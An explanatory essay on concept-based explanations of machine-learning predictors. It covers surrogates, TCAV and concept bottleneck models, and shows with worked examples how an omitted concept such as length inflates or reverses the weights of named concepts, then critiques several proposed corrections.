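# Omitted concepts, completeness scores and residual pathways in concept explanations

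## What is a concept explanation, and when is its vocabulary incomplete?

A concept explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's predictions in terms of properties that people already have words for. For example, a model might take the text of a restaurant review and predict how many stars the reviewer gave. Some methods explain such a prediction by marking the individual words that influenced it, such as "lobster" or "waiter". A concept explanation instead uses properties such as the quality of the food or the service, which a reviewer can convey in many ways. The approach developed mostly for images, where a single pixel means nothing to a person. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on one branch of the field in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that over 80% of them deal only with images.

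The predictor is the model whose predictions need explaining. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (the property is present), with values in between when the property is a matter of degree. The concept vocabulary is the fixed list of concepts that an explanation may use. A named concept is a property on that list, and an omitted concept is a property that the predictor relies on but the list lacks.

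Much of the work on text uses the same small vocabulary: food, service, noise and ambiance. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers labelled each review positive, negative or unknown on each of the four concepts, using unknown when the review didn't mention the concept. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, noise is unknown, and the overall rating is four stars out of five. Crowdworkers also rewrote reviews to change one concept while keeping the others the same, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. In the toy example, making the waiter friendly raises the rating to five stars. These pairs allow a direct check on an explanation, because its estimate of the effect of service can be compared with the change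 in the predictor's output when only the service differs.

### Explaining a finished predictor

One family of methods leaves the predictor as it is and fits an explanation afterwards. The simplest version is a surrogate, a small model trained to imitate the predictor from the concept scores alone. Abraham and colleagues include one in their comparison, a logistic regression on the concept labels, and Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, build theirs on a linear function. Code positive as +1, negative as −1 and unknown as 0, and a fitted surrogate might look like this (the weights are invented):

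stars = 3 + 0.8 × food + 0.5 × ambiance + 0.7 × service + 0.2 × noise

For the lobster review, the sum is 3 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.7 + 0, or 3.6 stars. The explanation is the list of terms, which shows that food added 0.8 and service subtracted 0.7. Changing service from negative to positive would add 1.4. Fitting the weights requires no access to the predictor beyond its outputs on a collection of scored reviews. The fit targets those outputs rather than the stars that reviewers gave, so if the predictor is wrong about a review, a good surrogate is wrong in the same way.

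*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other well-known approach, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which uses the predictor's internal activations. These are long lists of numbers, one per layer, that a neural network computes from each input. To test for "complains about service", an analyst runs some reviews that complain about service and some random reviews through the predictor and records the activations at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and moving along it makes the activations more like those of a complaint about service.

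To calculate sensitivity, we take the activations that the lobster review produces, move them a very small step along the vector, and see whether the predictor's score for four stars rises or falls. Kim and colleagues repeat this for every input of a class and report the fraction for which the class score rises. Any set of examples, even a random one, yields a vector, so they also relearn the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random examples and discard concepts with inconsistent results. Abraham and colleagues adapted the method to restaurant reviews, keeping the sensitivity for each review instead of the fraction. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) applies the method to a classifier of abusive language, with hand-picked texts defining concepts such as explicit and implicit racism related to COVID.

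A surrogate's weights come from a single fit, so the named concepts have to share the predictor's output among themselves. TCAV tests concepts one at a time, and its vocabulary is whatever the analyst thought to test. A high TCAV score for service shows that service is related to the prediction, but doesn't show how much else is. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that several concepts may each be mildly related to the output while nobody has found the main one.

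### Building the concepts into the model

The second family changes the model itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea of predicting a set of human-specified concepts from the input, then computing the output only from those predicted concepts. The output is f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept scores and f turns the scores into an answer. They graded arthritis in knee x-rays through ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and identified bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. For f, they used a small neural network on the x-rays and a linear layer on the birds. A linear f is by far the most common choice in the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed.

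*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applies the design to restaurant reviews. A language model converts the text into a long vector, an added layer reduces that vector to one score per concept, and a linear step computes the rating from those scores. Each concept contributes its score times its weight. If the lobster review gets −0.9 for service and the weight is 0.7, service lowers the predicted rating by 0.63 stars.

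The bottleneck's sum has the same form as the surrogate's, but it is the last step of the model's computation rather than an imitation of a computation that happens elsewhere. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) object to after-the-fact methods because a concept may describe a model's internal state well without being used to compute the prediction. The bottleneck resolves this problem only for the last step. How the model turned the text into a service score of −0.9 remains as opaque as in any other neural network.

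A bottleneck also permits interventions. If the model scores service as positive for a review with a rude waiter, a person can overwrite that score with the correct value and recompute the rating without retraining the model. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value inside the model, so it shows what the model would have predicted, not how better service would have affected the restaurant.

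### Where the vocabulary comes from

In medicine, experts often write the list of concepts. Radiologists themselves use the ten x-ray findings to grade arthritis, which makes the findings about as good as a vocabulary gets. But an expert's list records how the task ought to be done, and a predictor trained on data may do it differently. Gao and Chen also note that different experts or automated systems can pick different concepts from the same data, and that complete annotation is rarely available in practice.

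When people annotate the concepts, labour is a different limit on the vocabulary. An annotator may have to read a whole text to decide on one concept, as Tan and colleagues observe, and each added concept means another pass over the data. Four concepts for restaurant reviews is a workable number for a crowdsourcing project, but it leaves out things people mention about restaurants, such as price.

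Language models can list many concepts with little effort. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT in place of domain experts and prompted it once per class. This gave 476 concepts for the 14 classes of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts. Scoring the concepts was harder because, by their count, asking a language model about every concept in each of the 560,000 training texts would take about 267 million queries. They instead used a smaller model to measure the similarity between each text and each concept's wording, and took that as the score. Tan and colleagues gave ChatGPT the concepts that people had already chosen and asked what else matters. For film reviews, people had chosen acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and ChatGPT added the soundtrack.

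A language model prompted about a class lists what generally goes with that class, regardless of how the predictor works. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of image work, where the list often comes from the class names alone. Such lists are unlikely to include a habit peculiar to one predictor, such as marking down reviews with spelling mistakes. Tan and colleagues also drop generated concepts that seldom occur in the data. This is sensible for accuracy, but it can remove a rare property that decides the prediction whenever it occurs.

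Researchers can instead find patterns in the data or the model first and name them afterwards. Ranjbar and colleagues do this, partly because useful concepts in text depend on task and context and are hard to list in advance. They concede that not every pattern learned this way will have a clear human name. Kim and colleagues had already acknowledged more generally in 2017 that no interpretation will cover all the concepts people have.

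### Incomplete for the predictor, or for the label

A vocabulary can be incomplete relative to the predictor or relative to the label. Suppose two reviews have identical scores for food, service, noise and ambiance. If the predictor gives them different ratings, something outside the vocabulary affects its output, and the vocabulary is incomplete relative to the predictor. If the reviewers themselves gave different ratings, and something in the text would have distinguished the two reviews, the vocabulary is incomplete relative to the label.

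A list of concepts can be incomplete for the label but complete for the predictor, or the other way around. If diners care about price but the predictor doesn't use it, the four concepts can fully account for the predictor's ratings but not for the true ones. If diners care about exactly the four listed concepts but the predictor also gives misspelled reviews lower ratings, the list is incomplete only for the predictor. This second case is the serious one for anyone auditing the predictor, and further study of what diners want would not reveal it.

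The literature often conflates completeness with respect to the labels and completeness with respect to the model. Knab and colleagues use the labels: concepts are complete if, once they are known, the input holds no further information about the right answer. Kůr and colleagues use the model, and define completeness as how well the concepts can reproduce its outputs. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) mixes the two. Its definition refers to explaining the model's prediction behaviour, but its formula counts how often the concepts lead to the true label, and it adds that the same score can assess concepts against a dataset with no model involved. The difference matters a good deal when the predictor makes systematic mistakes, but hardly at all when it is nearly always right, because its outputs and the labels are then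 nearly the same. A completeness score measures how well the named concepts alone recover a target, so interpreting it requires knowing whether that target is the model's outputs or the labels.

### Leakage

A concept bottleneck model's output depends only on its concept scores, so the scores are complete relative to the predictor. The named concepts may still be incomplete, because a score can carry information beyond what its concept's name covers. This is called leakage. Cagliyan and colleagues describe leakage as features that bypass the bottleneck. That description can mislead, because the extra information passes through the bottleneck as part of a concept's score.

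Suppose price affects ratings but is not on the list. Two reviews praise the decor equally, and one adds that the meal was a bargain. The ambiance score should be the same for both. But if training rewards accurate ratings, the model can improve by scoring ambiance at 0.9 for the bargain and 0.7 for the other, because the last step turns that difference into a difference in star ratings. A person reading the explanation sees a restaurant with slightly better ambiance. Anyone who corrects the ambiance score also erases the information about price that the model had stored in it.

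An incomplete vocabulary is a defect in the list of concepts, but it encourages leakage, a defect in their scores, because information that would improve the prediction has no score of its own. How much information leaks depends on the training. Koh and colleagues describe joint training, which trains g and f together and so lets the concept scores shift to suit the final task, and independent training, which trains g on the concept labels alone. Knab and colleagues associate leakage with joint training, to a lesser degree with sequential training, and more with continuous scores than with discrete ones. With independent training and yes-or-no concepts, an incomplete list mostly lowers accuracy.

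Leakage can also enter through the concept labels. Sun and colleagues correct their automatic scores by setting a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT proposed that concept for a class other than the text's own. If ChatGPT proposed "rude service" for unfavourable reviews, for example, a favourable review that mentions a rude waiter gets a training target of zero for that concept. The target then depends on the review's class as well as on what the review says about the service.

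Koh and colleagues suggested supplying the missing information through a direct connection from input to output, alongside the concepts. This residual pathway can recover accuracy, but they warned that it may also carry information about the named concepts, so that correcting a concept's score no longer changes all of the model's information about that concept. A surrogate fitted to a finished predictor has no such pathway, and its concept scores are fixed before the fitting begins. An omitted concept's contribution to the predictor's output must therefore either remain as error or be misattributed, through the surrogate's weights, to named concepts that happen to correlate with it.

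## Why does leaving out a concept inflate the importance of the others?

The more closely an omitted concept correlates with the named concepts in the texts used to fit a surrogate, the more of its influence ends up in their weights rather than remaining as error. Econometricians call this distortion of the weights omitted-variable bias.

The simplest case has two concepts. The predictor computes

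f = b1·c1 + b2·c2

where c1 and c2 are concept scores that average zero, and b1 and b2 are fixed weights. Only c1 is in the vocabulary, so the surrogate has the form w·c1. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the w that minimises the average squared gap between w·c1 and f. To find it, split c2 into a part that c1 predicts and a remainder:

c2 = d·c1 + e

The number d is the slope of c2 on c1, meaning how much c2 rises on average when c1 rises by one. The remainder e has no correlation with c1. Substituting this into the predictor gives

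f = (b1 + b2·d)·c1 + b2·e

No multiple of c1 helps to predict e, so the best w is b1 + b2·d. The extra b2·d is the misattribution, the credit c1 gets for c2's influence. The surrogate can't reproduce b2·e, which remains as error.

### A scorer that mostly rewards length

A hypothetical model scores chatbot responses as 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length. Both concepts are standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the slope d is the correlation between them. The analyst's vocabulary includes politeness but not length. If the correlation is 0.6, politeness gets a weight of 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.8, four times its true weight.

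| Correlation between politeness and length | Politeness weight in the scorer | Politeness weight in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate gives politeness more weight than the scorer gives length. The error grows with the correlation, even though the surrogate can reproduce more of length. If polite responses tend to be shorter, the surrogate gives politeness too low a weight. At a correlation of −0.2, politeness seems not to matter, and at −0.6 its weight is negative, so a scorer that rewards politeness appears to punish it.

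The scorer is the same in every row and only the collection of responses differs, so two analysts with different collections could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A bigger collection of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

The bias vanishes if b2 = 0, meaning the predictor ignores the omitted concept, or if d = 0, meaning the omitted concept doesn't vary with the named one. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer give essentially the same conditions for experiments in which people read texts and then respond. They show that randomly assigning texts to readers isn't enough to remove the bias, because each text carries many properties at once. They reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals, and in about two-thirds of the 29 survey experiments, an unmeasured property of the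 text could have confounded the one under study.

An analyst can arrange the second condition by choosing polite and impolite responses of equal length, but only if they have already thought to consider length.

### The same error in real text models

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) produced this error on purpose. They estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier by comparing its average score on long and short film reviews. For a yes-or-no concept, this difference in averages equals the weight that a one-concept surrogate would give it. Length itself has little bearing on sentiment, so the true effect should be close to zero. They then resampled the reviews to strengthen the correlation between length and sentiment in steps, from a collection in which half of the positive reviews were long to one in which all the positive reviews were long and all the negative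 ones short. The apparent effect of length grew with the correlation, although the classifier never changed. An estimate based on rewriting the reviews stayed near zero throughout.

Reber and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human preferences, often to train another model. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The reward model gave lower scores to text with typos, so comparing average scores made the initial vowel seem harmful, and more so as they added more typos. In another test, helpfulness had a real positive effect on a reward model's scores, and its apparent effect grew as they made helpful responses more complex.

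These correlations were artificial and sometimes extreme, so they don't show how large the error is in ordinary use. On several leading reward models and public datasets, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the rewriting method did, and smaller ones for sentiment. Nobody knows the true effects in these models, and the rewriting method makes assumptions of its own. Still, the gap suggests that the "length bias" of reward models may be largely an artefact of how people measured it. Length was the hidden cause in the invented scorer, but here it seems to have received credit for the effects of other concepts. The mistake can also affect engineering decisions. One of the models was meant to correct several biases of another, including length bias. The rewriting method showed a smaller improvement on length than the simple comparison did,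 and its estimates suggest that the model may have started to penalise complexity.

### Several named concepts

With several named concepts, the importance wrongly attributed to each is still b2 times a slope. The slopes now come from regressing the omitted concept on all the named concepts at once, so each slope reflects what its concept adds to the others in predicting the omitted one.

Suppose the vocabulary for the response scorer also includes detail, which the scorer ignores. Length correlates 0.6 with politeness and 0.8 with detail, and politeness and detail correlate 0.5 with each other. Regressing length on both concepts gives slopes of 0.27 for politeness and 0.67 for detail. Politeness therefore gets a weight of 0.47, which is closer to the truth than the 0.8 it gets when detail is left out, but detail gets a weight of 0.67 when its true weight is zero.

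Adding a concept can even make a correct weight wrong. If politeness and length were uncorrelated, a fit on politeness alone would give it the correct weight of 0.2. Adding detail, with the same correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 as before, lowers that weight to −0.33. Detail serves as a proxy for the omitted length, but it also varies with politeness, and the fit subtracts that part by lowering the weight on politeness.

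Accounting for more concepts tends to improve the estimate of one concept's effect when the added concepts also affect the outcome. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) tested this on Amazon reviews. It generated the number of "helpful" votes for each review from ten categories of words, such as internet slang, plus some noise, so the true effect of every category was known. It then estimated the effect of one category at a time while accounting for between two and nine of the others, and the estimates approached the truth as that number rose. The ten categories included every cause in the test, but an analyst of a real predictor doesn't have a complete list of causes.

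Lin and colleagues also adapt an upper limit on the bias that doesn't require a linear model. This limit is proportional to the product of how much of the outcome the omitted properties could explain and how much of the named property's presence they could explain. If either is zero, so is the bias, as in the two-concept case.

Weights can be very misleading even when no named concept has much to do with the omitted one. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, analyse a predictor that depends only on a property u, which the vocabulary lacks. The two named concepts consist almost entirely of an irrelevant property v, with a trace of u in each. Suppose the first is 0.05u + 0.95v and the second is 0.03u + 0.97v. Least squares gives them weights of 48.5 and −47.5. With these weights, the v parts cancel and the traces of u add up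 to u, so the surrogate reproduces the predictor perfectly. A reader would conclude from the weights that two powerful concepts pull in opposite directions, when both are nearly irrelevant.

### Concept directions that point partly at something else

Concept activation vectors do not use a surrogate, but the examples that define the concept can introduce the same error.

Suppose that one unit of politeness moves the response scorer's activations one step along one axis, and one unit of length moves them one step along a perpendicular axis. An analyst collects polite and impolite responses whose average politeness differs by one unit. Because politeness and length have a correlation of 0.6, the polite responses are also 0.6 units longer on average. The arrow from the average impolite response to the average polite one therefore goes one step along the politeness axis and 0.6 steps along the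 length axis. Moving the activations along that arrow raises the score by 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.8, which equals the surrogate's weight.

A linear classifier trained on the two sets won't necessarily learn the exact direction of this arrow. If the activations encoded politeness without noise, the classifier could separate the sets by politeness alone. The noisier the encoding, the more length helps, and the further the learned direction tilts towards length.

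TCAV counts how often the score rises along the vector, so a small tilt in the vector can change the result greatly. If the scorer instead slightly penalised politeness, with a weight of −0.2, a step along the vector would still raise the score by −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 for every response, and politeness would get a TCAV score of 100%. Repeating the test with new random comparison examples wouldn't expose the problem, because every run uses the same polite examples, which are longer than average.

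### Unnamed, but in plain view

In the textbook case from economics, a study of schooling and wages omits ability because nobody recorded it. A predictor, by contrast, computes its output from a text that the analyst has in full. Anyone can count the words in a response, so length is missing from the explanation only because nobody put it on the list of concepts. Fong and Grimmer treat both the measured and unmeasured properties of a text as functions of its words, although the analyst doesn't know the function for the unmeasured ones.

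This gives the analyst of a predictor options that the economist lacks. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, asked whether polite complaints about financial services get faster replies. Politeness tends to go with other properties such as topic, brevity and sentiment, and an estimate that doesn't adjust for these can be arbitrarily far off. But an official who replies to a complaint reacts to what is in it, so under certain assumptions an analyst can adjust for the text as a whole without listing every property that matters. One assumption is that the other properties never fully determine whether a complaint is polite.

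This argument fits a predictor better than an official, because a predictor has no information besides its input. Gao and Chen rely on the same fact when they base their correction on the assumption that a numerical encoding of the text still contains the information the missing concepts would have provided.

The analyst can also edit a text and run the predictor again. Making a response more polite at the same length would raise the score by 0.2 per unit, which would show that the 0.8 is wrong but not why. The analyst has to edit carefully, because adding "please" and "thank you" also makes a response longer. Deleting a concept can fail for a related reason. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that a language model may still infer a person's race from their name after an editor removes any mention of race from the question.

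### What the wrong number is wrong about

A surrogate's weight of 0.8 for politeness is useful for prediction. If we know only that a response from the same collection is one unit more polite than average, the best linear guess is that its score is 0.8 above average. But the weight is wrong as a description of the scorer. A writer who relied on it would expect to gain 0.8 by making a response one unit more polite and changing nothing else, when the scorer would add only 0.2.

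The weights in a concept bottleneck model are harder to fault because they describe a step the model actually computes. Suppose someone trains such a model to predict the same scores with politeness as its only concept, and its last step multiplies the politeness score by 0.8. Raising the politeness score by one unit then raises the output by exactly 0.8, but the score may not measure only politeness. If it does, the model rewards politeness as a substitute for length, which it can't use, and its predictions are less accurate as a result. If information about length leaked into the score during training, the weight applies to a mixture of politeness and length that is labeled "politeness".

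The concept labels may carry such a mixture before training begins. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, model each labelled concept as the sum of a part that relates to the final answer and a part that comes from background factors, which also affect the input. In simulations where they knew the true concepts, larger datasets didn't remove the resulting error. In a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, they found that the photograph predicted 112 of the attributes better than the species did. This fits their account, though they acknowledge that plain noise in the labels could also produce it.

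As with the bottleneck, the name given to a concept vector may mislead, even though the sensitivity along that vector is a correct fact about the predictor.

### Deleting the true cause

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) show experimentally what takes an omitted concept's place. The experiment uses images, but the method works on a network's activations, and they expect it to carry over to text.

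Their method explains why a classifier got an image wrong. It starts from a bank of 168 concepts, such as snow, sofa and blueness, each with a direction learned from about 100 images that show the concept and 100 that don't. For a misclassified image, the method searches for a small combination of these directions that would correct the answer when added to the image's activations. If adding the snow direction makes the classifier recognise a dog it had missed, snow gets a high score as an explanation of the mistake.

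Abid and colleagues planted the right explanation in their classifiers' training data so that they would know it in advance. They trained 20 classifiers to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, and in each classifier's training images, one animal appeared only with a particular object or setting. The classifier trained on images of dogs only in snow later recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs elsewhere. Other planted causes had weaker effects. For example, the classifier trained on images of elephants only with buildings recognised 82% of elephants with a building and 72% without.

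With the full bank, the method worked well. On average, the planted cause was among the three highest-ranked concepts for 95% of the misclassified images. Abid and colleagues then deleted the planted cause from the bank and ran the analysis again on 50 mistakes per classifier. These are some of the concepts that ranked highest on average:

| Animal and planted cause | Top five concepts after deleting the cause |
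|---|---|
| Dog, bed | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Cat, keyboard | cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
| Dog, snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Dog, sand | water, airplane, horse, blueness, mountain |
| Bear, chair | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Cat, mirror | inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |

Tilted directions would account for much of this. Photographs of sofas and headboards often come from the same kinds of rooms as photographs of beds, so the sofa and headboard directions probably point partly toward beds. But the lists contain only ranks, so they don't show how much of the deleted concept's score each substitute took over. Some concepts on the lists also didn't rise because of the deletion. For the classifier trained on dogs in snow, "dog" and "muzzle" were sometimes the top two concepts even when the concept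 bank included "snow".

Abid and colleagues are optimistic about this result, writing that in almost all of the cases the substitutes are "hinting" at the missing concept, and that a rich enough bank can help a user identify a cause that isn't in it. This is convincing for bed, which most people could guess from sofa, bedclothes and headboard. The substitutes for chair suggest a dining room, which is close enough to be worth investigating. Mountain, car, minibike and headlight are a much poorer guide to snow, and someone who didn't know the answer might reasonably suspect roads.

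The hint also depends on the reader realising that something is missing. The method ranks whatever is in the bank, so some concept always comes first, and the ranking looks the same whether that concept is the cause or a substitute. In these experiments the substitutes were easy to spot because a sofa is no reason to call an animal a dog, but politeness is a good reason to give a chatbot's response a high score. An auditor who finds a weight of 0.8 on politeness sees a scorer that does roughly what its designers wanted, and has no reason to check whether length is the missing concept. With a vocabulary of four concepts rather than 168, there may also be only one substitute, which isn't enough to indicate what is missing.

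Even a reader who suspects that one concept is standing in for another can infer the real cause only if the two are related in meaning, whereas misattribution requires only that they be correlated in the data. For example, a reader who saw "starts with a vowel" as the explanation could not infer from it that the real cause was typos. Similarly, when Abid and colleagues applied their method to a classifier of skin diseases, the method sometimes gave "water" or "ashcan" as the explanation. They suggest that the directions for these concepts may resemble skin textures for which the bank had no concept, and that users can easily discard such artefacts. That may be sensible advice for skin diseases, but users who follow it will also discard some hints that a concept is missing from the bank.

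## Can the error be corrected without naming the missing concept?

An analyst who can't identify the missing concept may still want correct weights for the listed concepts. Researchers have tried adding unnamed variables to the surrogate, cleaning the concept scores using the labels, and editing texts to see how the predictor's output changes.

Checking any of these methods requires knowing how much a concept affects the predictor. With CEBaB's pairs of edited restaurant reviews, the true effect is the difference between the predictor's outputs on the two versions. Each output is a list of five numbers, one per star rating, so the effect is too. An explanation method has to estimate that list without seeing the edited version. Abraham and colleagues call the average distance between the true and estimated effects the ICaCE-Error, after "individual causal concept effect". They calculate it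 with three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, the cosine distance compares only their directions, and the norm difference compares only their magnitudes.

These true effects depend on the quality of the edits. For 99% of the edits, a majority of five crowdworkers agreed that the concept had changed as intended. But the crowdworkers labelled only the four named concepts and the overall rating, and many edits rewrote much of the review. A worker who adds a complaint about service also makes the review longer and more detailed, and we couldn't tell from the labels whether the extra length or detail affected the prediction.

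### Adding pseudo-concepts

Gao and Chen assume that the text still contains whatever the list of named concepts leaves out. Their method, MCCE, uses a language model to turn each review into a long series of numbers, called an encoding, and condenses it into a few columns. It then regresses each column on the named concepts and keeps only the part they don't predict, which becomes a pseudo-concept. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate to the predictor's output, using the named concepts and pseudo-concepts together.

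To create an incomplete vocabulary, Gao and Chen hid each of CEBaB's four concepts in turn, and then each pair. They compared MCCE with three other methods:

- Matching finds a real review that has the desired concept labels and uses it in place of the edited one.
- The S-Learner is the logistic-regression surrogate from the original CEBaB comparison, fitted to the named concepts alone.
- The causal proxy model is a second language model, trained on human-edited pairs to predict the predictor's output after an edit.

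These are the average errors for a predictor based on BERT, an older language model:

| Method | L2, one hidden | L2, two hidden | Cosine, one hidden | Cosine, two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Causal proxy model | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

MCCE clearly beats the S-Learner on L2 distance and roughly matches the causal proxy model without needing edited reviews for training. It also hardly gets worse when a second concept is hidden. The results are similar for two other predictors, based on RoBERTa and Llama 3. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias that hidden concepts cause, but their equations suggest a different explanation.

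### Why the weights don't change

According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result in econometrics, adding variables to a least-squares regression changes the existing variables' weights only if the new variables are correlated with the existing ones. The method removes this correlation from the pseudo-concepts.

The algebra is short. Let C be the table of named-concept scores, Q the table of pseudo-concepts and y the predictor's outputs. If v stands for the weights on Q, the least-squares weights on C are

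w = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(y − Qv)

Gao and Chen prove that CᵀQ = 0, so the Q term disappears and w = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy. A fit to the named concepts alone gives exactly the same weights, with the same bias.

The response scorer shows what goes wrong. It computes 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the encoding captures length perfectly. The pseudo-concept is then the part of length that politeness doesn't predict, or length − 0.6 × politeness, and the surrogate becomes

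score = 0.8 × politeness + 1.0 × (length − 0.6 × politeness)

This reproduces the scorer exactly, but politeness still has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2. The bias comes from the part of length that correlates with politeness, and MCCE discards that part. Gao and Chen make the pseudo-concepts uncorrelated with the named ones to avoid collinearity, where overlapping variables make weights unstable. As a result, any effect the two share is attributed entirely to the named concepts.

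The theorem holds exactly for least squares, the fit their equations specify. The S-Learner is a logistic regression, so its weights may differ from MCCE's, but the pseudo-concepts would not cause the difference.

### Where the improvement could come from

One possible reason the error is lower, even though the weights are equally biased, is how the comparison calculates an effect. Abraham and colleagues define the S-Learner's estimate as the difference between two surrogate outputs, one with the new concept value and one with the old. For both MCCE and the S-Learner, Gao and Chen instead take the surrogate's output with the new value and subtract the predictor's real output on the original review. Any gap between the surrogate's and the predictor's outputs on the original review then counts as part of the estimated effect.

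For example, a response of average politeness that is two units longer than average gets a score of 2.0. Making it one unit more polite at the same length would raise the score to 2.2, so the true effect is 0.2.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner, difference of two surrogate outputs | 0.8 − 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| S-Learner, minus the real score | 0.8 − 2.0 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
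| MCCE, minus the real score | 2.8 − 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

MCCE's error is less than half of the S-Learner's in the second row, although both give politeness the same wrong weight. The pseudo-concept indicates that this response is long, so the surrogate's output matches the response's original score and nothing spurious enters the subtraction. Calculating the S-Learner's estimate as a difference of two surrogate outputs removes the same error without any pseudo-concepts. Over the whole collection, the root-mean-square error would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, and all of the remaining error is misattribution.

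This doesn't prove that the improvement on CEBaB came from better fit alone, since real encodings and five-class predictors are messier than the example. But Gao and Chen don't report a comparison with the S-Learner calculated in the original way, which would separate the two explanations. Another result shows how well the pseudo-concepts help the model fit. When they trained MCCE to predict the crowdworkers' star ratings directly, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.72 with one concept hidden and 0.71 with two, compared with 0.72 for BERT.

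The example assumes that the pseudo-concepts stay fixed when politeness changes. Gao and Chen's formula for a single text leaves this unclear, because it calculates the pseudo-concepts from both the named scores and the text. If we keep length at 2, raise politeness to 1 and recalculate the pseudo-concept, it drops from 2 to 1.4. The surrogate then gives 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2, and the estimated effect is the correct 0.2.

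That would correct the error, but only if the encoding contains length and nothing else. Gao and Chen take their encoding from the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, which contains almost everything the classifier needs for its answer, including the named concepts. In the extreme case, the encoding is the score itself. The pseudo-concept is then score − 0.8 × politeness, so raising politeness by one unit adds 0.8 to the surrogate through the politeness term and subtracts 0.8 through the pseudo-concept, and politeness appears to have no effect. The estimate can therefore be 0.8, 0.2 or 0, depending on what the encoding contains and whether the pseudo-concepts change, and an analyst who doesn't know about length can't tell which is right.

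### Averaging the scores within each label

Bahadori and Heckerman try to correct the concept scores themselves. In their causal graph for bird photographs, the species determines the bird's true attributes, which affect the photograph. A hidden factor, such as the lighting, affects both the photograph and the score that an annotator gives each attribute.

Their remedy is to replace each annotated score c with E[c|y], the average score of all examples with the same label y. If the lighting is unrelated to the species, its contribution averages out to the same constant for every species, so it no longer affects comparisons between them. One network then learns to predict these averages from a photograph, and a second predicts the species from them. The label serves as what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that is related to the quantity of interest but not to the hidden factor.

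For example, an annotator gave one photograph of a pelagic cormorant the maximum score of 1 for a green back, probably because of the image's colour and reflections. The species average is 0.12, and the corrected model gives the photograph 0.11.

In simulations with known true concepts, the corrected scores were closer to the truth than the ordinary ones. Given enough data, they recovered the truth perfectly when the label and the hidden factor affected separate directions in the space of concept scores. On the bird photographs, the correct species was among the model's top five predictions 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. The average correlation between the concept scores predicted from the photograph and those predicted from the species rose from 0.41 to 0.51. Bahadori and Heckerman also deleted the concepts each model ranked least important and retrained the last step. The corrected model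 lost proportionally less accuracy, which suggests it ranked the concepts better.

The bird results are weaker evidence than they look. For each concept, the prediction from the species is the species average, and the corrected model trains on these averages, so we would expect a higher correlation with them even if the averages described individual birds poorly. The accuracy may have risen for a related reason. A list of 312 averages practically identifies the species, so a network that learns to predict the list can use anything in the photograph that helps to identify the bird, whether or not a concept on the list describes it.

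This does little harm if the hidden factor is lighting, but it can make things worse if an omitted concept helps to predict the label. Suppose again that price affects a restaurant's star rating but isn't on the list. Annotators score ambiance perfectly, and we replace each score with the average ambiance among reviews with the same star rating. A place with dull decor and very low prices gets five stars, so its new ambiance score is the average for five-star reviews. A model can learn to predict such scores better by looking for mentions of price, because the correction has added information about price to ambiance scores that had none.

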